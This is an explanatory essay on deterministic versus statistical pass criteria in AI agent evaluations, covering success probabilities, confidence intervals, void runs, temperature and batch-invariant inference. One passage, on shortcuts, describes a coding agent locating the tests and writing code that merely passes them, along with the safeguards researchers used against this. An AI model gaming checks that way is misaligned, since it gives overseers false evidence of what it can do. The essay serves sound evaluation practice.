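# Deterministic and statistical pass criteria in AI capability tests, and how to specify their randomness

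## The parts of a test and the probability behind a result

An AI capability test gives an AI system a task and decides, from what the system does, whether it succeeded. Ordinary software tests work the same way. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that one run of such a test is enough because a conventional program always returns the same output for the same input. An AI system, however, may succeed once and fail once when given the same task twice under identical conditions.

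Evaluators can handle chance in test results in two ways. A deterministic verdict is the outcome of a single run, taken as final with no allowance for chance. A statistical verdict is a conclusion about how often the system would succeed, based on many runs. Both are appropriate in some cases, but reporting one as the other causes a good deal of confusion.

Companies use such results to decide which models to release, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds that the choice of safety standards also depends on them. Randomness affects comparisons between models too. Developers often announce improvements of two or three percentage points, but when Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding benchmark ten times per system, a system's score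 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

### A refund that the agent must refuse

In an example test, an AI agent runs the customer chat for an online shop and can look up orders and pay refunds. The shop accepts returns for 14 days. A second language model, following written instructions, plays a customer who writes in 35 days after her purchase, wants a full refund, and threatens bad reviews if she doesn't get it. The agent should refuse the refund.

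The dates and the threat come from a scenario in *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models manage other people's emotions. The set-up is closer to that of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), where a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline follows a written policy and a language model plays the customer. There, too, the agent should refuse some requests, such as one from an airline customer who wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids.

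The *system under test* is everything on the shop's side of the chat: the model, the shop's instructions for it, the tools for orders and refunds, and the software that connects them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws the same boundary, since evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its surrounding software together. If the shop adds "keep loyal customers happy" to the instructions, it has a new system under test, and the old results may no longer apply even though the model is the same.

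The *scenario* is the described situation and its task, which here includes the policy, the 35-day-old order, and the customer with their specific instructions. A *run* is one complete attempt by the system, here a conversation from first message to last.

The *check* is the procedure that decides from the record of a run whether the run succeeded. For the shop, a simple check looks in the order database after the chat ends and passes the run if there is no refund for this order. Yao and colleagues use this type of check, comparing the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. Checking only the conversation can give the wrong result. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the reservation exists.

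Still, the simple check would pass an agent that never answers the customer, or one that promises a refund but never issues it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own check, which can pass an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm.

A different check can also reverse the result of the same conversation. Zhu and colleagues scored the refund scenario by the simulated customer's mood and trust at the end, on a scale from −1 to +1. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeated the 14-day rule turn after turn, and the customer ended up angrier than she began, for a score of −0.81. That run passes the shop's check. A version of the model with extra training asked what was wrong with the product and offered a credit for the time she had lost, which scored +0.38. The shop has to decide whether a credit counts as a refund before the first run, because afterwards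 it will be tempted to choose whichever answer gives the better score.

The simulated customer is a *test agent*, the general term for a simulated user, opponent or partner that the system interacts with during a run. The test's designers choose how stubborn the customer is. Zhu and colleagues instruct their simulator not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly, and a softer instruction would make the test easier. The customer also adds randomness. In τ-bench, a language model writes the customer's messages anew in each run, so the wording changes while what the customer wants stays the same.

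Some of the chance in a test comes from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns one starting number into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The starting number is called the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The shop's evaluator might use a generator to choose the customer's name, the product, and how many times she asks before giving up. If the evaluator records the seed, they can test a second system with the same customer details. In a side experiment with multiple-choice science questions, Zhu and colleagues used a fixed seed for each question to shuffle its four answers, so that the model saw them in the same order before and after training. The seed controls only that generator's choices, and the wording of the chat may well vary for other reasons.

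None of this vocabulary is standard yet. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requested comments on draft guidance in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge and asked which terms the field should standardise. "Scenario" is the term most likely to mislead. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) use it for a whole setting, such as retail with its tools and starting data, which contains many separate tasks.

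| Term | Anthropic | Milletarì and Kundu | Bhardwaj |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | agent (model plus harness) | agent configuration | agent |
| Scenario | task | instance | test scenario |
| Run | trial | sample | trial |
| Record of a run | transcript | sample trajectory | execution trace |
| Check | grader | grader | evaluator |
| Success probability | success rate | true success probability | true pass rate |

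### A run as a draw

If the shop could repeat the refund scenario endlessly under the same specification, the share of successful runs would settle at some number between 0 and 1, called the *success probability*, p. Each run is like drawing one ball from an urn in which a share p of the balls are white, then putting it back. The shop can't observe p directly, just as the person drawing can't look into the urn.

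Milletarì and Kundu treat p as a fixed number for a given system, task and check, though the evaluator generally doesn't know its value. The outcome can vary from run to run, but p stays the same. The value of p depends on the system and the check as well as the task, since another agent may do better or worse on the same task, and a stricter check would lower p for both agents.

The *observed rate* is the share of successes in the runs that the evaluator actually made. How far is it likely to stray from p? Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The long-run average of these scores is p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and a failure lies p below it, so the average squared distance, which statisticians call the variance, is

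p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, their variances add up. The number of successes in n runs therefore has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root:

standard deviation of the observed rate = √(p(1 − p)/n).

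Suppose that the shop's agent refuses the refund in 90% of runs, so p = 0.9. For one run, the formula gives a standard deviation of √0.09 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. A single run can only produce a rate of 0% or 100%, so the result is 10 points too high nine times in ten and 90 points too low one time in ten. Ten runs reduce the standard deviation to 0.095, but results still vary widely. The agent will get ten out of ten about 35% of the time, and seven or fewer about 7% of the time. With fifty runs, the standard deviation is 0.042, and the agent will succeed in 41 to 49 of them in about 97 of every 100 repetitions of the test. Because the formula takes a square root, halving the standard deviation requires four times as many runs.

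The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that p stays the same. Either assumption can fail unnoticed. If the company that serves the model updates it halfway through, the second half of the runs may have a different p. If all fifty runs use one seed, and so simulate a customer with the same name, product and patience, they may estimate p quite well for that customer but give very little information about other customers. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than the formula predicts, especially for agents, so the figures above are probably somewhat optimistic for a real customer-service system.

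A model's scores can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. A different model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. An evaluator who ran each model only once might therefore have seen a large gap between them or none at all. These scores include partial credit, so the formula for successes and failures doesn't apply to them directly.

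### Intervals and false passes

An evaluator can't observe p directly, so they have to estimate it from the observed rate. They usually do this with a *confidence interval*, a range of values for p computed from the data. If the agent refuses in 45 of 50 runs, a common method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.96. The values of p in that range are the ones that fit the data reasonably well.

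The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains p, not the chance that p lies between 0.79 and 0.96. If a hundred evaluators each made fifty fresh runs of the same agent and computed an interval in the same way, about 95 of the intervals would contain p, but no evaluator could tell from their own data whether theirs did. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the guarantee applies to a long series of intervals, never to a single one, and only if the assumptions behind the computation hold.

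Even people trained in statistics make these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the misreadings in every group, including researchers, statisticians and people who teach methodology.

The shop wants the interval to help it decide whether to let the agent talk to customers. To decide, it needs a *pass threshold*, which is the success probability a system must reach, and a *verdict*, which is the conclusion about the system. The verdict is "pass", "fail", or, if the runs don't provide enough evidence for either, "inconclusive". If the shop sets the threshold at 0.95, a *false pass* is a verdict of "pass" for an agent whose true p is below 0.95.

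How often that happens depends heavily on the rule. An agent with p = 0.8 would wrongly pay one refund in five. It passes 80% of the time if the rule requires success in a single run, but only about 11% of the time if the rule requires success in all of ten runs. The stricter rule also rejects more good agents. An agent with p = 0.97, comfortably above the threshold, will fail at least one of ten runs about 26% of the time, and the shop will then reject it. Statistical verdicts set limits on the probability of both kinds of error before testing starts.

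### One score, three questions

Suppose the shop's evaluator runs the test once, the agent refuses, and the report reads "refund policy: 100%". A reader could take that figure as an answer to any of three questions.

The agent paid no refund in this run. If the check works and the database is intact, this is a fact, and further runs could not change it.

The run hardly narrows down p, the probability that the agent produces this result. An agent with p = 0.97 would very probably have produced it, but an agent with p = 0.5 would also have produced it half the time.

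A *capability claim*, a statement about what the system is able to do, goes beyond p, because p belongs to one scenario under one specification, whereas an ability is supposed to show up across many. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, treats a capability as an abstract concept that no test measures directly. It also cautions that a model may have abilities it doesn't display under default settings. A low rate may therefore reflect poor instructions or unsuitable tools, so a capability claim needs an argument that connects it to the runs.

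Even a clear failure can be misleading about what a model can do. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The check correctly recorded that the run failed the written criterion, but that result would be poor evidence that the model can't handle flight bookings.

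The refund test has a different difficulty. The shop's agent can clearly write a refusal, but the shop wants to know whether it will keep refusing when customers plead, threaten or lie about having a sick relative. Fifty runs against a single simulated customer with one fixed set of instructions are only indirect evidence of that.

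## Verdicts from a single run

Under a deterministic verdict, one run decides: the shop's agent passes if it refuses the refund and fails if it pays.

The term "deterministic" is confusing because people apply it to three different things. A check is deterministic if it always gives the same result for the same record, as the shop's lookup in the order database does. A system is deterministic if it always behaves the same way in the same situation. A verdict is deterministic if the evaluator's rule lets one run decide. Any of these can be true without the others. When a referee tosses a coin before a football match, the check is deterministic because everybody who looks at the coin sees the same side, and the verdict is deterministic because the rules let one toss decide, but the coin is still random.

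*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where repeated runs received similar scores because the scoring procedure gave the same score to quite different courses of action. The steady scores were evidence of "scorer stability rather than agent determinism". A few identical results don't show that a system is deterministic either. *SaaS-Bench* reports that one model scored 0.10 three times on the expense task and describes this as a sign of a deterministic failure. It may be, but a model that scores 0.10 in half its runs has a one-in-eight chance of doing so three times in a row.

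### The argument for letting one run decide

One run can settle a claim about a system if three premises hold:

1. The check is repeatable: a second look at the same record would give the same ruling.
2. The system would do the same again in the same scenario.
3. The scenario is what the claim is about.

A conventional program often satisfies all three. If a function returns 5 for 2 + 3, it will keep returning 5 until someone changes the code, and the programmer claims no more than that.

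Now take a shop agent that wrongly pays in one run out of ten. The database lookup is perfectly repeatable. Suppose the shop's claim concerns only this customer and this order, so that the scenario fits the claim. The argument still fails, because the agent would not always do the same thing again. Nine times in ten, an evaluator who runs the test once will see a refusal and conclude that the agent refuses. Otherwise, the evaluator will see a payment and conclude that it pays. Neither conclusion holds for every run. If two evaluators make one run each, they will reach opposite verdicts in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if neither makes a mistake.

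Real agents can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. *AgentLens* (2026) reports running the same coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers deliberately picked a mid-range model that was likely to vary, so half is probably a high figure. Evaluators can't eliminate this variation just by setting a model's temperature to 0, which in theory makes it choose the same words every time. When Bjarnason and colleagues did this, scores varied between runs about as much as before, partly because of how the hardware and software do arithmetic.

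### What regrading can establish

The best evidence for a repeatable check comes from *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026), a test of video-game programming. Eleven combinations of model and agent software each attempted 110 tasks, and each task was to write a missing feature for an existing game. Once an agent had finished, hidden tests ran the game, often with several networked players, and a submission passed only if it passed every test. The researchers then graded all 1,210 submissions again on fresh machines, and every verdict stayed the same.

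A game engine does not run identically each time, because the timing of frames, physics and network messages varies slightly. The tests therefore start from controlled conditions, such as fixed positions and scripted actions, and wait for a result up to a time limit instead of counting frames. Even so, 10 of 11,307 individual test results differed between the two gradings. None of these differences changed a verdict, so each must have occurred in a submission that also failed for another reason.

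Regrading tests the finished code again without having the agent write it again, so it is no evidence that the agent would repeat its performance. Each combination attempted each task once, and La and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much the attempts vary. A combination that solved a task might solve it every time or only half the time, and regrading would give the same result either way.

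A repeatable check can also be wrong. If the researchers had left out the tests that play a full game session, the best combination would have scored 63.6% instead of 46.4%, and the inflated verdicts might well have been just as repeatable. To check whether the full set of tests catches bad work, they planted one fault in each of 567 copies of correct solutions, and the tests rejected 550. Two experts also reviewed 195 submissions and upheld every verdict.

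### When a failed run should count

In tests with simulated people, a run can also go wrong through no fault of the system under test. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in an office job for one simulated working day, among colleagues played by language models. In one task the agent is a television programming director. A network broadcast has displaced a local show, and the agent must not offer the show's advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing.

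The researchers argue that a failed check should count against the agent only if five conditions hold. They include that the expectation must be *knowable*, as it is here because the agent's files include the advertiser's contract, which contains the rule about the sales manager. The expectation must also be *achievable* in the office as the designers set it up. The check must be *discriminating*, failing the behaviour it names and passing what it should pass. Before using a task, the researchers test these conditions as far as a machine can. A model workday must pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong workdays per task must each fail the checks written for them.

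The other two conditions concern the individual run. The situation must be *posed*, meaning that the agent actually faced it, and the check must be *decidable* from the run's record. If a scripted event did not occur as written, the run is void and isn't scored. In a side study of 810 runs, the researchers threw out twelve: nine because the company serving the agent's model had a fault, two because a simulated colleague had not sent its scripted line word for word, and one because some of the colleagues' turns were lost. For valid runs, a language model judges each check "pass", "fail" or "undecidable" and quotes its evidence. The run passes only if every check passes, and it stays unscored if any check is undecidable. After a fault that the agent did not cause, the researchers try again, making up to three attempts in all, but a run that hits the two-hour limit counts as it stands. In the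 main study, 53 of 6,000 runs never got a grade.

Rules for deciding which runs are void matter most when a single run decides the verdict. Counting one void run as a failure lowers an average over 300 runs by at most a third of a percentage point, but it can reverse a one-run verdict. The evaluator also needs to write these rules down beforehand to avoid being tempted to look for a fault in any run that came out badly.

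Barres and colleagues had their judge grade each of 1,057 runs three times, and it gave the same verdict all three times on 98.1% of them. But the judge is slightly lenient. Two people reviewed and discussed a sample of runs, and they failed eight of the 73 that the judge had passed.

The agent is much less repeatable than the judge. The strongest agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, did the advertiser task three times. It met all twelve checks in one run, but in the other two it offered a slot it was not entitled to offer. Across the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it passed 47 in every run and 15 in none. Results were mixed on the other 32, about a third of the total, so a single run of any of those tasks could have produced either verdict.

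### One success, one violation

A single run can settle some claims, even when the agent's behavior is random. If the shop asks whether its agent can ever pay this refund by mistake, one run in which it does shows that it can, whatever happens in later runs. The same run refutes the claim that the agent never pays it. Logicians would call the run a witness for the first claim and a counterexample to the second.

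| Claim about the shop's agent | After one refusal | After one payment |
|---|---|---|
| It can refuse | proved | open |
| It can pay by mistake | open | proved |
| It never pays | open | refuted |
| It refuses in at least 95% of runs | open | doubtful |

For the criterion in the last row, a single run gives evidence about whether the agent passes but can't settle it. An agent that meets the 95% threshold pays in at most one run in twenty, so a single payment is fairly strong evidence that the agent falls short, while a single refusal is only weak evidence that it passes.

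These arguments do not depend on whether the system would do the same again. They do depend on the check being right about this particular record, which is harder to guarantee when the evaluator searches for violations. If a check raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless runs, a search through a thousand of them will turn up about ten apparent counterexamples. Someone should therefore read the record of an apparent counterexample before announcing it.

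No number of clean runs can prove "never" as conclusively as one violation disproves it. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that this limit is severe even for Boolean circuits, which are simple deterministic systems that turn a string of n bits into an answer. A circuit's errors can all fall on a few inputs that the tester never tries. Telling a perfect circuit from one with a few errors can therefore take a number of queries that grows roughly as fast as the number of possible inputs, 2ⁿ, divided by the number of errors. A tester can estimate average performance from random samples without knowing how the system works inside, but establishing "never" or "always" requires some knowledge of the system's structure or enough time to try every case.

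### Luck, memory and shortcuts

"The system can do it" is a stronger claim than "it can happen", though the two are easy to confuse. Philosophers have argued for decades about the step from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't do it again. Alfred Mele distinguishes two senses of ability. In the simple sense, anyone who rolls a six was able to roll a six, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result. On Romy Jaster's account, a person has an ability only if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to.

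Work on AI systems has mostly adopted the stricter sense. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success probability to separate a stable capability from "lucky guesses". Under either standard, one success is not enough to show that a model has a capability.

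A single pass is stronger evidence of ability when luck is less likely to have produced it. Random guessing gets a four-option question right one time in four, but it does not produce a working game feature of several hundred lines. A pass in *GameEngineBench* is therefore good evidence that the agent could do the task on that occasion, though not of how often it would succeed. Someone who only needs the code doesn't need to know the success rate, because they can keep the submission that works. When the concern is harm, such as leaking a customer's address, a failure counts even if it was accidental, because the harm has still occurred.

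A single failure can mislead in the same way, because a model sometimes fails at a task it can usually do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists an unstable generation, an ambiguous question, and an error in the software that extracts the answer as other possible causes.

Memorised answers are harder to detect, because repeating the test does not expose them. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man named Kevin can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has already seen these vases, with the answers, in an auction catalogue, he will get them all right every time. That result is repeatable, but it does not show that he can tell genuine vases from forgeries, so the tester needs different vases rather than more runs. La and colleagues took their tasks from public game projects. They blocked web access and removed the version history,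 but the original code could still have been in a model's training data.

A system takes a shortcut when it passes a check without doing what the check was meant to detect. A coding agent, for example, might find the tests and write code that does nothing but pass them. To prevent this, La and colleagues added their tests only after the agent had finished, and replaced any test folder it had left behind. They scanned the logs of 1,202 attempts and found no access to tests or solutions. The remaining eight attempts had timed out without saving a log. A run that passes through a shortcut is still a witness, but to the claim that the agent can get this check to pass. If the developer has claimed that the agent never tampers with tests, the same run may be a counterexample.

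### Clear, cheap and easy to audit

A one-run rule reports what happened in a single run, but readers want to know about the agent. An agent with a success probability of 0.9 will pass some one-run tests and fail others. One-run rules remain popular, understandably, because anyone can understand "it refused" or "it paid", whereas a success probability takes some explaining. But a rule such as "pass if the agent refuses in at least 49 of 50 runs" is almost as easy to follow.

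Single-run verdicts are also cheap, which is the strongest argument for them. The best-scoring combination in *GameEngineBench* cost $19.56 per attempt on average, or about $2,150 for one pass through the 110 tasks. Ten passes would cost ten times as much. Whether the extra passes are worth the money depends on the claim. Bjarnason and colleagues urge repeated runs especially when the improvement to be measured is small. A gap of forty points rarely comes from chance alone. The shop's refund conversation is short, so there is little excuse for running it only once. Where repeats are too expensive, the evaluator can still report what happened in the run without estimating the success probability.

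Finally, a single run is easy to audit. A sceptical reader can go through the whole conversation in a few minutes, but nobody will read a thousand of them. With many runs, an evaluator can still keep every record and have people read the failures and a random sample of the passes. A single record also doesn't show how many other runs there were. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, and nothing in the record of that success would reveal the failed runs.

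Barres and colleagues write that a deployed agent "has one workday to get right, not the best of three". This is a reason to require a high probability of success on each workday, since the advertiser gets only one email and can't ask for the average. It could be mistaken for a fourth argument for single-run verdicts, but measuring that probability takes more than one run, and Barres and colleagues themselves ran every task three times.

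## Why identical runs differ

Suppose the shop's evaluator runs the refund test twice, with the same model, instructions, order and customer. The agent refuses the refund in one run and pays it in the other. The difference could have come from any of six sources.

| Source of variation | What it could look like in the refund test |
|---|---|
| Token sampling | The agent happens to open with "Certainly" instead of "Unfortunately" |
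| Numerical differences | The model's server is busier, and a near-tie between two words goes the other way |
| Tools and network | The order lookup times out, so the agent never sees the purchase date |
| Time limits and machine resources | The agent runs out of time before it answers |
| Test agent | The simulated customer threatens a bad review in her first message instead of her third |
| Model-based check | A judging model counts a store credit as a refund on one reading but not on another |

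### Temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then draws one token at random. The *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score zᵢ, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Say the shop's agent can begin its reply with "Unfortunately", which has a score of 2, or "Certainly", which has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 it begins with "Unfortunately" 88% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that to 73%, and at 0.2 "Certainly" appears only about once in 22,000 replies. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

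Even a small chance of divergence at each token adds up, because a run contains so many draws. If two runs had a 99.9% chance of agreeing at each token, they would agree on all of the first 1,000 tokens only 37% of the time.

Evaluators can't always set the temperature to 0 to try to make an agent repeatable. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that Anthropic model ignores any temperature the user sets. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message that rejects every value except the default of 1. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation and grammar, ran into the same restriction with some reasoning models, so it left the setting out for those models and marked their scores with an asterisk.

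For models that do accept the setting, Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, warns that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

### How other users change the arithmetic

If the software always picks the token with the highest score, it can pick a different token only if the scores change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains how that happens.

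Differences between identical runs start with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, and loses the other two fours in the same way, so its answer is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010. The exact sum is 1012. Real chips work in binary, but the order of addition matters there too. Horace He took eight numbers that should cancel to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different answers.

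He argues that processor timing is largely not why the order of addition changes between two identical requests. A graphics chip has many processors working at once, and a common explanation is that it adds their results in whatever order they finish. But the routines that a model normally uses to produce text do not let the finishing order affect the sum. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

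The order does depend on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two processors and four numbers per request. When a request is alone, the routine splits its numbers between the processors to keep both busy, and each adds one pair. When there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right, since both have work without splitting any request. With rounding at each step, a request containing 1000, 4, 4 and 4 would get 1010 when processed alone and 1000 in the batch of four.

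Finally, the number of other people using the server sets the batch size. If everyone sent exactly the same requests again, the server would repeat all its answers. But the shop's evaluator sends only their own requests and doesn't know what others are sending, so for them the load is random.

These rounding differences are usually far too small to affect the output. But when two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues its reply from a different token. According to *M-GATE*, temperature 0 limits the variation to near-ties, whereas sampling can change the answer wherever the model is less than certain.

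He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Since only eight runs diverged there, most of the variety must have arisen later.

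The eighty texts would not necessarily get different results, since a check on Feynman's birthplace should accept both versions. *MemCode* (2026) reports how much scores can vary on a question-answering test about long conversations. GPT-4o-mini answered the test's 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0, and its best and worst totals differed by only 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. More than 13 answers may well have changed, since gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On questions that require several facts, accuracy was 62.8% in one run and 65.6% in another.

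### Removing the variation, at a price

To fix this, He rewrites the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

Deterministic servers are slower because no single order of operations is fastest for every batch size. In He's test on a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

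Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in deterministic mode. The developers sent one model the same prompts 50 times, varying the makeup of the batches. A single prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, but only one in deterministic mode.

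By late 2026 the option was widely available but still not standard. SGLang leaves it off by default. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta that users must switch on. vLLM's version runs on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and a separate vLLM page adds Huawei's. The vLLM developers list several dozen models they have tested it on, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V3. With SGLang, users can also repeat a random draw at higher temperatures by sending a seed with the request.

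In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in both programs in September 2026. They varied the batch, as He did, but also varied other things that change on a busy server, such as whether it reads a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses stored work from an earlier request. They then compared the models' raw scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's passed with one set of kernels, but with another, the scores from generating a text matched those from rereading it in only 3 of 384 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs had mismatches in every category.

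Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so its failure there doesn't contradict the documentation. The test is also stricter than most evaluators need, because a difference in the last bit of a score seldom changes a token. But an evaluator who switches on a deterministic mode should check that it works for their model. Qin and colleagues built their own server, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and is backed by a formal proof.

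The slowdown is probably the bigger obstacle. Zhao and colleagues measured cases in which batch-invariant kernels cut a server's text output by as much as 74%. Their alternative keeps most of the fast kernels and pads each batch with dummy entries to a constant size while the model is writing, so that the order of addition never changes. In one test, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds on a standard server, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with padding. The guarantee covers one combination of hardware and software, so a new chip or a program update may still change the output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism can force its whole batch onto the slow kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one example. It suggests that this may be why people mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

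None of this helps an evaluator who uses a closed model over the internet, because only the company that runs the server can choose its kernels.

### From one token to a failed task

The best evidence on how much this matters for agents comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran coding agents repeatedly on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from public software projects. The agent has to change the code, and automated tests determine whether it has solved the problem.

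They combined three open models with two *scaffolds*, the software through which a model acts, and ran each pair at its usual temperature and at 0. That makes twelve configurations. With ten passes through the 500 tasks for each, they collected 60,000 runs. (The paper sometimes speaks of six configurations, but its results tables list all twelve.)

| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved at the usual temperature | Tasks solved at temperature 0 |
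|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between passes, in percentage points. The gap between the best and worst of ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the configurations. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, a gap of 5.4 points.

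The paper's summary mentions standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six configurations at that setting. None of the six had a lower standard deviation at temperature 0 than at the usual temperature. This doesn't show that temperature 0 increases variation, because a standard deviation computed from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter.

Temperature 0 can, however, lower the score. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 with one scaffold and 15 points lower with the other. An evaluator who uses this setting to get steadier results may measure a worse agent than the one customers will use. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) keeps the temperature at 1.0, the default for most providers, to measure agents as companies deploy them.

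A standard deviation of one or two points in the benchmark score is compatible with a lot of chance on individual tasks, because the score is an average over 500 tasks. Even if every task were a fair coin toss, the score's standard deviation would be only √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token to find where they diverge. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the typical pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Even token 56 is very early, since runs can continue for thousands of tokens after that.

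In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run correctly guessed the file's location and went straight there, but put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and solved the task. The runs diverged while the model was reasoning, before it had used any tool, so a slow or faulty tool can't have caused the split.

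Each choice affects what the agent sees next, which in turn affects its later choices. This is probably why agents' scores vary more than scores on short questions, although the *MemCode* and SWE-Bench Verified results come from different models, so they aren't a clean comparison.

Scores vary most between runs on single long tasks. On the expense task in *SaaS-Bench*, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.10 and 0.70 in three runs. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68. *SaaS-Bench* restored the business software to the same starting state before every run and concludes that the software can't explain the differences. That seems mostly right, since a reset removes anything left over from earlier runs. But it doesn't guarantee that every page will load equally fast, and a model grades some of the benchmark's checks.

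Such large swings are possible because later steps depend on earlier ones. In another *SaaS-Bench* task, an agent had to register a company as a customer and then send it invoices. The agent also filled in two fields with a contact person's name, and the accounting program created a private customer under that name. The agent attached everything that followed to the wrong customer. The check for the customer record was worth one point out of 33, but the agent lost ten because of the mistake. An agent that left those two fields blank might have kept those points.

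A step limit makes this worse. An agent that wastes fifty steps on an unfamiliar menu may not have enough left to finish a task it could otherwise complete.

### Tools, networks and machines

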